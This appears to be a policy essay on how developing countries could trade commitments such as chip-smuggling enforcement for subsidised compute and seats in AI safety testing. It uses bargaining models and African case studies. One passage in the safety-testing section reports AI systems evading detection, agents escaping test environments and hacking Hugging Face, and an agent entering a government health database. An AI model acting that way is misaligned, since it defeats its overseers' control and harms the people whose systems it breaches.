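# Subsidised Compute and Joint Safety Testing as Bargaining Goods for Developing Countries in AI Governance

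## Computing power, safety testing and the exchange being proposed

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models. Some proposals for international AI governance would give these countries' institutions computing power, a part in testing AI models for safety, or both, if their governments accept a commitment such as adopting a safety standard or stopping smugglers from moving controlled chips through their ports. The providers are the governments and companies that control the chips, cloud services and models, and the recipients are the countries that gain access.

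*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes the exchange as making access to AI's benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols. It treats this as one form of benefit sharing, its term for any effort to speed international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Much benefit sharing is unconditional. A donor who buys diagnostic software for a clinic because the clinic needs it is giving aid. The same software becomes a bargaining good only if the donor would withhold it from a government that refused the terms.

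Few states could act as providers of frontier technology. Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main hosts of frontier companies as of January 2025, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. They follow the World Bank in defining low- and middle-income countries as those with a gross national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. The split between providers and recipients does not follow income exactly, because China was both a frontier state and a middle-income country by this definition. China also often speaks jointly with the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations.

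### What compute does and why it is scarce

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, adapt and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine. Developers can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one user is taking up all its capacity.

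Training takes the most compute. The developer passes vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts its internal settings, which for a large model can use thousands of chips in one data centre. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes in Swahili. This usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training. Running the finished model takes little compute per question, but the total grows with every user and every copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models need.

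The usual unit of computing power is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. To illustrate the range with hypothetical round numbers, a university team that fine-tunes a model on 64 chips for a week uses about 10,750 GPU-hours, while a company that trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses 24 million, more than two thousand times as many. A recipient therefore learns very little from a promise of "compute" that doesn't specify a quantity.

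The supply of AI chips is tight because a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them, including design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues call this supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when buyers want more. Rich governments are constrained too. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) found that Meta had bought 30 times as many H100s, then the leading AI chip, as the British government had procured for its new national research facility. Governments also restrict supply through export controls. Because the hardware is physical, its holders can deny others access, which is part of the reason compute appears in proposed bargains.

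A recipient can rent compute or own it. With cloud access, the user rents chips in a company's data centre and sends work to them over the internet. The user needs a decent connection and a way to pay, but does not have to buy the chips or run a cooling plant. However, the company sets the terms and can suspend the account. The Tony Blair Institute describes language-model researchers who could not find enough compute in their own country and had to send their data abroad, where it was subject to foreign technology companies' conditions.

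Owning chips gives a country more control and more to look after. It needs steady electricity, engineers, spare parts and some plan for replacing hardware that ages fast. There is also a halfway case, in which a foreign cloud company builds a data centre inside the country. Data can then stay at home, and the chips still belong to the company. (Access to a finished product such as ChatGPT is different again. A user of a chatbot draws on the developer's compute but cannot put it to any other purpose.)

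### What a safety evaluation needs

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. To find out whether a model could help somebody break into a hospital's computers, for example, a government's testers build dummy systems, give the model a series of break-in exercises and count how many it completes. To study behaviour, they give the model ordinary work with some opportunity to cheat or exceed its instructions, and watch what it does. To check the safeguards, they pose as malicious users and try to get answers that the model should refuse. The testers repeat each exercise many times because a model can respond differently to the same request. They set the scoring rules beforehand so that laboratories running the same test can compare their results.

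Recent incidents show why a government outside the frontier might want a part in safety testing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts a case documented by the panel, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day the Council met, the Australian prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database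 of health statistics. Australia is not on Dennis and colleagues' list of countries with frontier companies, and its case shows that a model's failures can affect a country that did not help build or test it.

Testers first need access to the model. Anyone can question a published model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has released. Access to a closed model before its release, or to a version with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's permission. Testing also requires engineers who can build a test environment that the model cannot escape, and specialists in fields such as biology or computer security who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

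Safety testing also uses compute. Testers must find their own chips to run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model usually runs on the developer's chips. Someone still has to pay for that usage, and long tests of agents are expensive. The two goods in the proposed exchange therefore overlap, and access to a model is of little use to an institute without a budget for running it.

The need that English-speaking laboratories most easily overlook is testing in other languages. A safeguard that works in English can fail in Amharic or Bengali. Machine translation of an English test may miss slang, local political insults or the street name of a drug, so native speakers need to write the prompts and judge the replies. Developing countries have those speakers, so they can contribute to joint tests as well as benefit from them.

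At the Council meeting, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier AI capabilities, Xinhua reported. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. The value of such systems to a developing country depends on which states get access to the models and who pays for their testers.

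### Who has compute and who can test

The Tony Blair Institute's audit covers 2023 and uses scores by the research group Omdia for 55 countries on 25 indicators. The United States had 29.3 million servers installed and China 15.8 million. The United States, China and Germany together housed 60 per cent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and East Africa had none. In about 26 of the 55 countries (47 per cent), no major cloud company offered local access to parallel computing, which machine learning needs. The sample left out most of the world's poorest countries, so the share worldwide was probably higher.

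These numbers predate the largest wave of data-centre building, and the institute counted ordinary servers along with AI chips, so they are a better guide to the pattern than to anyone's present holdings. The pattern seems to have lasted. According to the Group of 77 (2026), the UN scientific panel's first preliminary report, published by July 2026, found that computing infrastructure, models and technical expertise remained highly concentrated. The Group is the developing countries' bloc and had an interest in stressing the point.

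Few developing countries have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates AI models. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country among them. India announced its own institute in January 2025. The membership list overstates capacity, since some founding members, such as Australia, had not yet opened an institute when they joined.

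### Differences among developing countries

"Developing countries" is a loose label here. In its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the Group of 77 claims to represent two thirds of the world's nations, and an arrangement that suits one member may be useless to another.

The Tony Blair Institute sorted countries by their computing base, into groups that mixed income levels. It grouped India and Brazil with Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. These countries had fast growth in servers, moderate supercomputing and more data centres on the way, and the state had led much of the investment. Brazil's largest supercomputers, for example, came from Petrobras, the state-owned oil company. The institute placed Ethiopia and Ghana in its earliest stage of development, along with two European Union members, Hungary and Romania, and described that group's power grids as very unstable.

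Electricity matters so much because an outage stops a whole data centre. In the institute's data, countries with frequent power cuts scored worse on most of the factors behind computing capacity. Sub-Saharan Africa also had too few landing points for undersea internet cables. Yet the institute found server investment there growing about 13 per cent faster than the global average. Conditions also vary within the region, and Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal were attracting money for data centres.

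The value of a few hundred AI chips would depend on the country receiving them. An Indian research institute could probably house them, staff them and fill them with work within months, though it might want thousands. In a least developed country, a UN category for states with low incomes, weak health and education and fragile economies, the chips could sit idle until someone built a reliable power supply. Cloud credits would be more useful there, provided that the internet connection was reliable. Another option is a regional facility, and the Tony Blair Institute recommended that countries with young computing sectors pool their resources in this way. For safety testing, India could ask for early access to models for its own institute, while a smaller state might do better to send two or three specialists to an institute elsewhere.

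Forecasts of how much developing countries could gain from AI vary widely. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, cites the World Bank as saying that AI could bring these countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. It also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, under the right conditions. A finance minister who believed the World Bank's forecast would offer far more for access than one who believed the IMF's.

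### What developing countries asked for in September 2026

Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reported that AI was raised by 128 delegations, out of 194 speakers, at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The count came from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. The count includes rich countries as well as poor ones and does not show what each delegation wanted. Rahman heard recurring questions about control, accountability and equitable access.

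*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that governments outside the Western AI powers and China called for a greater role in making the rules and for wider access to AI capacity. A country could get one without the other, such as a vote on a safety standard but no chips. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI, which is a request about rules. Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping.

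Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that the Security Council took up frontier AI on 23 September, with executives from three leading companies among the speakers. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the session that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She said they should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write. In Dunya News's account, she spoke about who writes the standards and about economic balance, but did not specify an amount of compute or a testing programme.

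The bloc's requests for resources were more explicit and came before the September debates. In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 listed computing capacity among the disparities it wanted the world to address and asked for financing and technology transfer. Civil society groups have gone further and called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. This would be a global public compute facility open to researchers from developing countries.

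A demand for access becomes an offer to trade only when the recipient names what it will do in return, such as inspecting chip shipments or requiring safety tests before a model goes on sale, and makes that act conditional on receiving something specific. The Group of 77 (2026) came close to this in May 2026, when it told a UN session that talks on accountability and oversight could be meaningful only alongside concrete efforts to close the technological divide, including technology transfer on concessional (easier than market) terms. It also objected to standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement. A negotiator could read this as an opening, since paying for that capacity would make the standards possible. But the bloc offered no particular commitment in return, and each member would have to decide whether to make one.

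## What makes a benefit useful in a negotiation, and what each side can trade

Suppose a frontier state offers a million GPU-hours a year to a poorer country with a busy port. The GPU-hours are a bargaining good if the frontier state provides them only in exchange for some act other than payment, such as searching cargo for smuggled chips, and the poorer country wants them enough to do it. They are aid if the frontier state asks for nothing in return, and a sale if it asks for the market price. If the poorer country argues that it has a right to them because AI's gains should reach everyone, it is claiming an entitlement.

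In practice, an offer can be hard to distinguish from aid or a sale. Dennis and colleagues note that a frontier state may exchange benefits for diplomatic support implicitly as well as explicitly, and an implicit exchange looks much like aid. They also warn of arrangements that oblige the recipient to use only the providing company's cloud. This is closer to a sale with deferred payment, because the company can recover its discount later from a customer that cannot easily switch providers.

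Claims of entitlement are common in UN debates but have a poor record. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call fair distribution a praiseworthy aim that "barely influences decision-making". They cite global health, where, despite several international agreements, developing countries have usually failed to obtain pandemic products in return for the genetic resources that researchers in rich countries used. Theirs is an informed judgement, as they do not measure how much appeals to justice matter in AI talks, but it is still a good reason to ask what a recipient could offer or refuse.

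### Side payments and issue linkage

A side payment is a transfer that persuades a party to accept an agreement it would otherwise reject. Issue linkage means negotiating two matters together, so that a party can concede on one in exchange for a concession on the other. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes transfers and linkage as probably the most popular strategies that economists have proposed for getting more countries to cooperate. Cash in exchange for cargo searches would be a side payment, while negotiating computing access and cargo searches together would be issue linkage.

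Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known linkages of their day looked like attempts by a strong country to extend its power from one issue to another. They used the economics of exchange to show that linkage could also benefit both sides. In a hypothetical example, one agreement would make country X worse off by 5 and country Y better off by 8, while another would make Y worse off by 4 and X better off by 7. Each country would reject the agreement that makes it worse off, but if they sign both, X gains 2 and Y gains 4.

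Linkage can also backfire. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied how adding or removing issues and parties affects a negotiation. An added issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side take more. A port country might agree to search cargo in exchange for compute, but walk away if the provider added a demand about its UN votes. Sebenius notes that complexity, transaction costs and the need for information can change these effects.

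No outside authority can force a sovereign state to keep its word, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to keep complying. Economist Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) reports that, under this constraint, compensating payments by themselves have virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. Each rich country would like the others to make the payments. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Payments there shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs.

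Barrett's argument concerns public goods, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute. A worldwide safety standard is partly a public good, because a state could enjoy the added safety while ignoring the standard. A deal over one port is different because it is bilateral, and Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that bilateral agreements are easy to enforce, since each side can retaliate directly against the other. The provider could cut off the GPU-hours if the port country stopped its searches, and the port country could stop searching if the GPU-hours did not arrive. But if smugglers moved to the next port, the provider would need the cooperation of neighbouring countries too, and the public-good problem would return.

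### When each side would agree

A simple model shows what has to be true for a bargain to happen. The recipient joins if

*g + pS ≥ c + d*

Here *g* is what the recipient gains from the agreement itself, such as safer AI products at home. *S* is the value of the promised benefit to the recipient, and *p* is the chance that the provider delivers it. *c* is the cost of complying, and *d* is the cost of depending on the provider. *d* is counted separately because, according to Dennis and colleagues, a recipient that has planned around a benefit can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws it.

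In an invented case, *g* = 2, *S* = 12, *c* = 10 and *d* = 0. If the recipient puts the chance of delivery at 0.6, the left side is 2 + 7.2 = 9.2, which is less than 10, so the recipient refuses. At 0.8 the left side is 11.6 and it joins. The threshold is *p* = (10 − 2)/12, or two thirds. The provider can therefore turn a refusal into agreement by making its promise more believable, without adding chips to the offer. Greater dependence raises the threshold. If *d* rises from 0 to 2, the recipient needs a probability of at least 0.83, so it refuses at 0.8.

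The provider offers the benefit if

*qV ≥ k + r*

where *V* is what the recipient's compliance is worth to the provider, *q* is the chance that the recipient complies, *k* is the cost of the benefit and *r* is the added risk from sharing it. The risk can be strategic as well as technical. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between a leading and a lagging state, which encourages the laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. To continue the invented case, let *V* = 10, *k* = 5 and *r* = 2. The provider then makes the offer only if it thinks compliance at least 70 per cent likely.

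If both sides are certain to keep their promises, adding the two inequalities gives *g + S + V ≥ c + d + k + r*. Cash is worth about as much to the recipient as it costs the provider, so *S* and *k* cancel, and a deal is possible only if the value the commitment creates outweighs the burdens of compliance, dependence and risk. A benefit worth more to the recipient than it costs the provider adds a surplus of *S − k*, which can make a deal possible where cash would fail.

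The values of *S* and *g* both depend on what would happen without the deal. *S* should count only what the deal adds. If a recipient could rent similar computing time from a rival provider without conditions, the conditional offer is worth only the difference. Dennis and colleagues raise a related worry, that benefit sharing may be redundant because market forces could spread AI's benefits quickly anyway. As for *g*, a country that already gains enough from a safety standard will adopt it without a subsidy, so offering one would not change what the country does. Recipients therefore have a motive to understate *g*, which gives providers a reason to doubt them.

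Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and *p* and *q* are the least certain. Climate economists face the same difficulty. *Financial Transfers* (2019) models side payments under different timings and different degrees of commitment by the payer. The credibility of a promise depends partly on which benefit is promised.

### Which benefits can carry a condition

A provider can attach conditions to a benefit if it can withhold the benefit from countries that don't join the agreement and withdraw it from members that break their commitments. The recipient must be able to verify that it received what the provider promised. It also helps if the benefit is worth more to the recipient than it costs the provider. The main candidates differ considerably on these points.

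| Benefit | Can the provider withhold it from non-members? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can the recipient verify delivery? | Is it worth more than it costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, in GPU-hours | Sometimes, mostly when chips would stand idle |
| Chips shipped to the recipient | Yes | Only later deliveries and support | Yes | Seldom while chips are scarce |
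| Published test results | No | No | Yes | Yes, but everyone gets them |
| A seat in the testing | Yes | Future rounds only | Partly | Probably |
| Access to a closed model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often |
| An open-weight model | No, once released | No | Yes | Yes, but everyone gets it |
| Cash | Yes | Future instalments only | Yes | No |

Safety testing appears twice because the term covers two benefits, access to published findings and participation in the testing itself. If an institute posts its findings online, a government can read them without signing an agreement, so the findings are useful but give it no reason to sign. Participation means helping to choose what the testers measure, handling the model before release, seeing the methods and raw results, and training staff on the job. A provider can restrict all of these to members.

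A provider would probably not want to withhold safety-test findings, because a warning about a dangerous model also protects the provider if it stops an attack that would have crossed borders. Dennis and colleagues describe a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. It makes sense to publish safety warnings for everyone and bargain over participation in the testing.

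Model access divides in a similar way, between closed and open-weight models. Companies can and do block whole countries from using closed models. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and in parts of Ukraine. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, by contrast, was widely available around the world. But people in most developing countries could already use the closed models too, which limits what a provider can ask in return for ordinary access. A special price, early access or a version for testers would be worth more in a negotiation.

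The power to withdraw a benefit helps the provider and worries the recipient. A cloud company can suspend an account in minutes, which makes cloud compute an excellent way to enforce a promise but also gives it a high *d*. Shipped chips keep working after a dispute, at least until they need parts, and staff who have learned to run a safety evaluation keep the skill. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) advise weaker states to insist on systems that are "usable, maintainable, and exitable", with contracts and data formats that let them change supplier. A recipient that can leave has less to fear from joining, but the provider loses some of its hold and may then put a lower value on *q*.

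Money and metered computing time are the easiest benefits to verify. A tester can check that it has access to a model, but it is harder to tell whether that model is the version the company will release, with the same tools and safeguards.

Cash lacks the last property almost by definition. Compute may lack it too, because a GPU-hour costs the provider whatever another customer would have paid for it, which is a lot when chips are scarce. The gap between what compute is worth to the recipient and what it costs the provider is widest when capacity would otherwise stand idle, or when export controls stop the recipient from buying at any price. Where export controls are the obstacle, the provider's government can offer a licence to buy, which costs very little to issue, although *r* may be high. Including an extra team in a joint test takes some engineers' time and adds some security risk, but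 it gives the recipient training that it could hardly buy elsewhere. If the team tests in a language that nobody else on the project speaks, the provider also benefits immediately from its work.

### What developing countries can offer

A recipient's offer is useful in a negotiation only if the provider lacks what is offered and could not get it more cheaply another way.

Adopting a safety standard is the commitment that appears most often in proposals, but its value varies widely. A standard for training frontier models has no effect in a country where nobody trains them, but matters more in one that hosts large data centres or may do so soon. Rules about the use of AI in hospitals or banks apply everywhere, but they mainly benefit the country's own citizens, so they belong mostly in *g*. Compliance may also be doubtful. Cai and Guan warn that without money, tools and trained people, high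 standards become an administrative burden and build no real capacity. A provider that wants a high *q* may therefore have to fund the regulator in addition to the reward.

Enforcement against chip smuggling passes the test more clearly, because only a country's own officers can search cargo in its ports or inspect data centres on its soil. Dennis and colleagues point out that American restrictions on chip exports to China need other countries' help. So far the main partners have been Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are part of the chip supply chain. Developing countries could help at the other end of that chain, where chips pass through or end up. The offer is valuable only from countries that smugglers use. The provider could also take the cheaper route of threatening to cut off chip sales to a country that does not cooperate. This would be linkage as leverage, which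 Tollison and Willett found in most of the famous cases.

Some countries have leverage with companies because their markets are large. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and an important growth market for Google, and suggest that it could demand access to frontier systems on its own terms. But the companies already sell there, so to gain leverage India would have to threaten to restrict them, and restrictions would hurt its own users and businesses. Market access would also benefit the companies, whereas the safety commitments in these proposals mostly benefit governments and the public. It therefore seems better suited to winning local investment or lower prices than to securing a seat in safety testing.

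Minerals are already part of one arrangement, Pax Silica. Emrys Schoemaker, director of the Global Digital Governance Lab at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, describes it in an essay on the AI diplomacy of July 2026 as an American-led coalition that links chips, compute and critical minerals and admits countries according to their political alignment. A mineral gives its owner leverage if few other countries produce it and buyers have no substitute. Otherwise the provider can buy it on the open market and give up less than it would in a political bargain.

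Countries can also offer energy and building sites. Cai and Guan list capital, energy and infrastructure among the assets that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can turn into influence. Poorer countries with spare power and land could in principle do the same, but many of them have power cuts that deter data centre developers. Companies usually obtain sites through ordinary contracts. The host government has additional leverage through permits, taxes and the terms on which it lets foreign chips operate, but it may use most of that leverage to secure jobs and revenue.

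Language data is a more promising offer than its market price suggests. A speaker at a 2025 Internet Governance Forum workshop said Africa has more than 2,000 languages and warned of cultural bias if outsiders did the training (IGF, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025). *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes how Latin American institutions handle this problem. More than thirty contribute to LatAm-GPT, a regional language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre. They have assembled over 8 terabytes of data under licences that allow particular uses, such as training and evaluation, and the contributors generally keep ownership.

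A licence of this kind lets the holder grant or refuse access to data. If the same institutions published all their data openly, they would help more researchers but give up their leverage. Companies can also collect text from the web or hire native speakers, so the leverage is greatest where little text exists online and speakers are hard to reach. The experience with genetic resources is a warning, because developing countries held something researchers needed and still usually failed to secure a return.

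UN votes and legitimacy are the hardest offers to value. The Group of 77's members could pass or block most resolutions in the General Assembly, and only they can give their consent. Barrett's example of acting without it is Britain taking climate change to the Security Council. Many governments outside the Council were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the Assembly, where every country has a vote, and the debate ended with no resolution or statement. Schoemaker argues that legitimacy is the UN's special advantage, because it is the one forum where a state can take part without first choosing a bloc. A provider therefore needs these countries if it wants a global agreement on AI, but not if it is content to work with a dozen allies. Most Assembly resolutions are also non-binding.

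### Do most poor states have enough to trade?

The list favours countries that already have a huge market, a major port, cheap energy or a rare mineral. Most poor states have none of these in quantities that a frontier state would miss. Cai and Guan conclude that small island states and some of the least developed countries have less bargaining leverage than other developing countries and often have to accept off-the-shelf systems. Sharma and Munga make a similar point about compute, saying that India has bargaining power with global infrastructure providers that many smaller countries lack. Wiaterek and Snoeij say that researchers still need to map poorer states' sources of bargaining power.

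A small country may not need to offer much for a small benefit. The provider compares *qV* with *k + r*, and both may be small. Two places in a joint test cost far less than a data centre, and a provider might give them in exchange for incident reports from local hospitals and test prompts in two new languages. This reasoning seems right for small bargains, but it offers little support for the large transfers of compute that some governments want.

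Rivalry between providers could also lead them to offer more. Schoemaker describes how China opened a new cooperation body in July 2026 and pitched it to developing countries, while the United States was building up Pax Silica. A provider may value a country's alignment partly because the rival would otherwise have it. This gives the recipient an opportunity, though it risks merely exchanging one patron for another. The effect on safety is less certain, because competing providers may win a country over by dropping their conditions, and the recipient would then get the benefit without making any commitment.

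Advocates can also argue that if most countries police smuggled chips or dangerous uses of AI, the activity will move to those that don't, so it becomes worth offering benefits to states that were unimportant before. This argument is persuasive for a country that has a port or hosts data centres, but much weaker for one with unreliable electricity and little trade, which would be a poor place for either activity. Offering benefits only to troublesome countries also gives the others a reason to cause trouble.

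These replies answer the objection for some states and some benefits. A country with no relevant port, market or resource will probably get computing power as aid, if at all, unless it can bargain jointly with other countries.

### The Africa AI Council and the Africa AI Fund

African governments have gone furthest in trying this. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, leaders issued the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced by AI Expo Africa, 2025), which aimed to make the continent more competitive in AI and a leader in its ethical use. It also called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic capital (ITWeb Africa, *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*). In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance whose board includes 42 African heads of state, formally established the Africa AI Council. Schoemaker interprets the declaration and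 the council as an attempt to negotiate as a single digital market instead of as fifty-odd separate states.

In principle, a bloc improves both sides of the calculation. Together, its members have a market and a language base large enough to interest a provider. The provider can negotiate one agreement and support one regional facility, which lowers *k* for each country served. Shared use is already practical on a smaller scale. Sharma and Munga report that South Africa's public supercomputing centre serves researchers across southern Africa.

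Bargaining as a bloc is harder than sharing a computer. A bloc can withhold its market only if every large member refuses a separate deal, and a provider has an incentive to offer one to Nigeria or Kenya. Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will form a lasting bloc on AI, because they have very different capabilities, depend on different suppliers and want different rules. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute or local-language data. Sebenius's point about adding parties applies here too, since each new member brings something to trade but is also another government to satisfy.

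*The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025) describes the Council's mandate as providing recommendations, so it does not have the powers of a negotiator. Seven of its fifteen members are government ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include senior executives of Google and Microsoft, two companies that governments would be negotiating with in any talks about compute or model access. The executives' knowledge may help in designing a programme, but they would have a conflict of interest in deciding how hard to press for it.

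The Council's activity so far fits its advisory role. Its members first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) lists progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no exchange of commitments. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help the Council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (Africapreneurs, 2026) describes short projects in which officials and outside experts compare what has worked. These projects could make African governments better prepared for a negotiation, but they do not authorise anyone to conduct one.

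The Fund would strengthen the bloc in a different way, because a buyer with money can turn down bad terms. In July 2026, however, Schoemaker called it "far more announced than disbursed". In October, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving their own AI 10 Billion Initiative into delivery (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*, 2026). The next month Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026). Several funds may raise more money than one, but they make it less likely that African buyers will pool their money when they negotiate with providers.

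Safety testing may be an easier place to begin. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* recommends that the Council convene a temporary working group on AI safety and security and set up a permanent regional task force. The task force could hold one testing seat for many countries and send speakers of the languages each test required. It could start with a few dozen specialists and would not have to wait for anyone to raise $60 billion.

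## Subsidised compute: its forms, costs and value to the recipient

Compute is likely to be the most expensive part of any such bargain. Subsidised compute is computing power that a user gets below market price because someone else pays the difference. The payer may be a foreign government, a cloud company, a development bank or the user's own government. The money can buy time on other people's chips, the chips themselves or the building that houses them, and the recipient's freedom to use the machines depends on which of these it buys.

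### Six forms of subsidy

| Form | Who pays | Who controls the machines | What the recipient can do | How easily the provider can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Cloud company or donor | Cloud company | Train, adapt and run models until the credits run out | At once |
| Pooled facility | Donors or member governments | Host institution | The same, within its share of the time | At the next allocation or funding round |
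| Donated or discounted chips | Donor or manufacturer, with the recipient paying for power and staff | Recipient | Anything the hardware and licence allow | Only by withholding parts, software and replacements |
| Concessional loan for a data centre | Lender gives up some interest, borrower repays the rest | Borrower or its operator | Anything, once the centre opens | Hardly at all after the lender has paid out |
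| Joint purchasing | Recipients, at a lower price | Recipients or their shared operator | Whatever the purchased chips or services allow | Only by refusing the next order |
| Subsidised use of finished models | AI company or donor | AI company | Use a model, and sometimes adapt it with the company's tools | At once |

Cloud credits are vouchers for a company's computing services, and the company can hand them out quickly because the machines already exist. Amazon and Microsoft gave credits to African start-ups in February 2026, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). A company normally counts its credits at list price, so credits with a face value of $1 million may cost the company much less to provide.

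Credits also tend to tie users to one company. *Democratising Compute in India*, a February 2026 analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, proposes a voucher that works on any cloud meeting common technical standards. In return, users would have to publish their models and datasets. This would be a small example of conditionality (making a benefit depend on stated terms), and the terms would bind users but not their governments.

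In a pooled facility, several institutions share one cluster of chips, and time is allocated by a committee or under a set of rules. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes a cluster the university is setting up as part of a £58 million British and Canadian programme on AI for development. Researchers at partner institutions across Africa will log in with their own university's credentials. Those with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job offline, submit it when the connection returns and collect the results later. Researchers at the partner institutions will still depend on Cape Town's rules for allocating time, so the funders are also paying for a study of who gets access and what keeps others out.

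A pool can use existing machines. For example, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland launched with universities and other partners in 2024, gives researchers working on development problems time on European supercomputers.

Donated or discounted chips give the recipient the most freedom but also the most upkeep. A few well-placed machines can be useful. Tsado and Miller, in *Africa's AI moment*, describe a Tunisian start-up incubator that shared one Nvidia system among eight companies, which then attracted new investment. Both writers advocate shared computing for Africa, and they do not compare these companies with similar ones without such a system. On a larger scale, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) is placing small "compute nodes" near African start-ups and universities and expects them to cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year (*Africa's AI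 Moment*, 2025). With any physical transfer, the provider's government may also want to control where the chips go and who uses them.

A concessional loan charges interest below the market rate, and the subsidy is worth much less than the amount lent. Suppose a development bank lends $100 million for ten years at 3 per cent to a borrower who would otherwise pay 9 per cent. The borrower repays about $11.7 million a year. Discounted at 9 per cent, those repayments are worth about $75 million today, so the subsidy is worth about $25 million. Tsado and Miller say that African infrastructure projects pay extra to borrow although few of them default, which would make such loans especially valuable there.

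However, chips can wear out before the borrower has repaid the loan. Sahdev (2026) says in a newspaper column, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, that a chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap within about eight. A ten-year loan therefore makes more sense for the building, power lines and cooling than for the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), which compares nine global funds, suggests that finance linked to performance, or mixed with private money, may become viable once projects have clearer milestones and, in some cases, signs of revenue. A new public computing centre without paying customers would probably need grants first.

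In joint purchasing, several small buyers place one large order. The buyers pay for the chips, so it is a subsidy only if a government or the seller adds a discount. Tsado and Miller report that small African buyers face high prices and long delivery times because suppliers favour the giant cloud companies. A frontier state could help such a group without paying for chips by getting it an earlier place in the queue.

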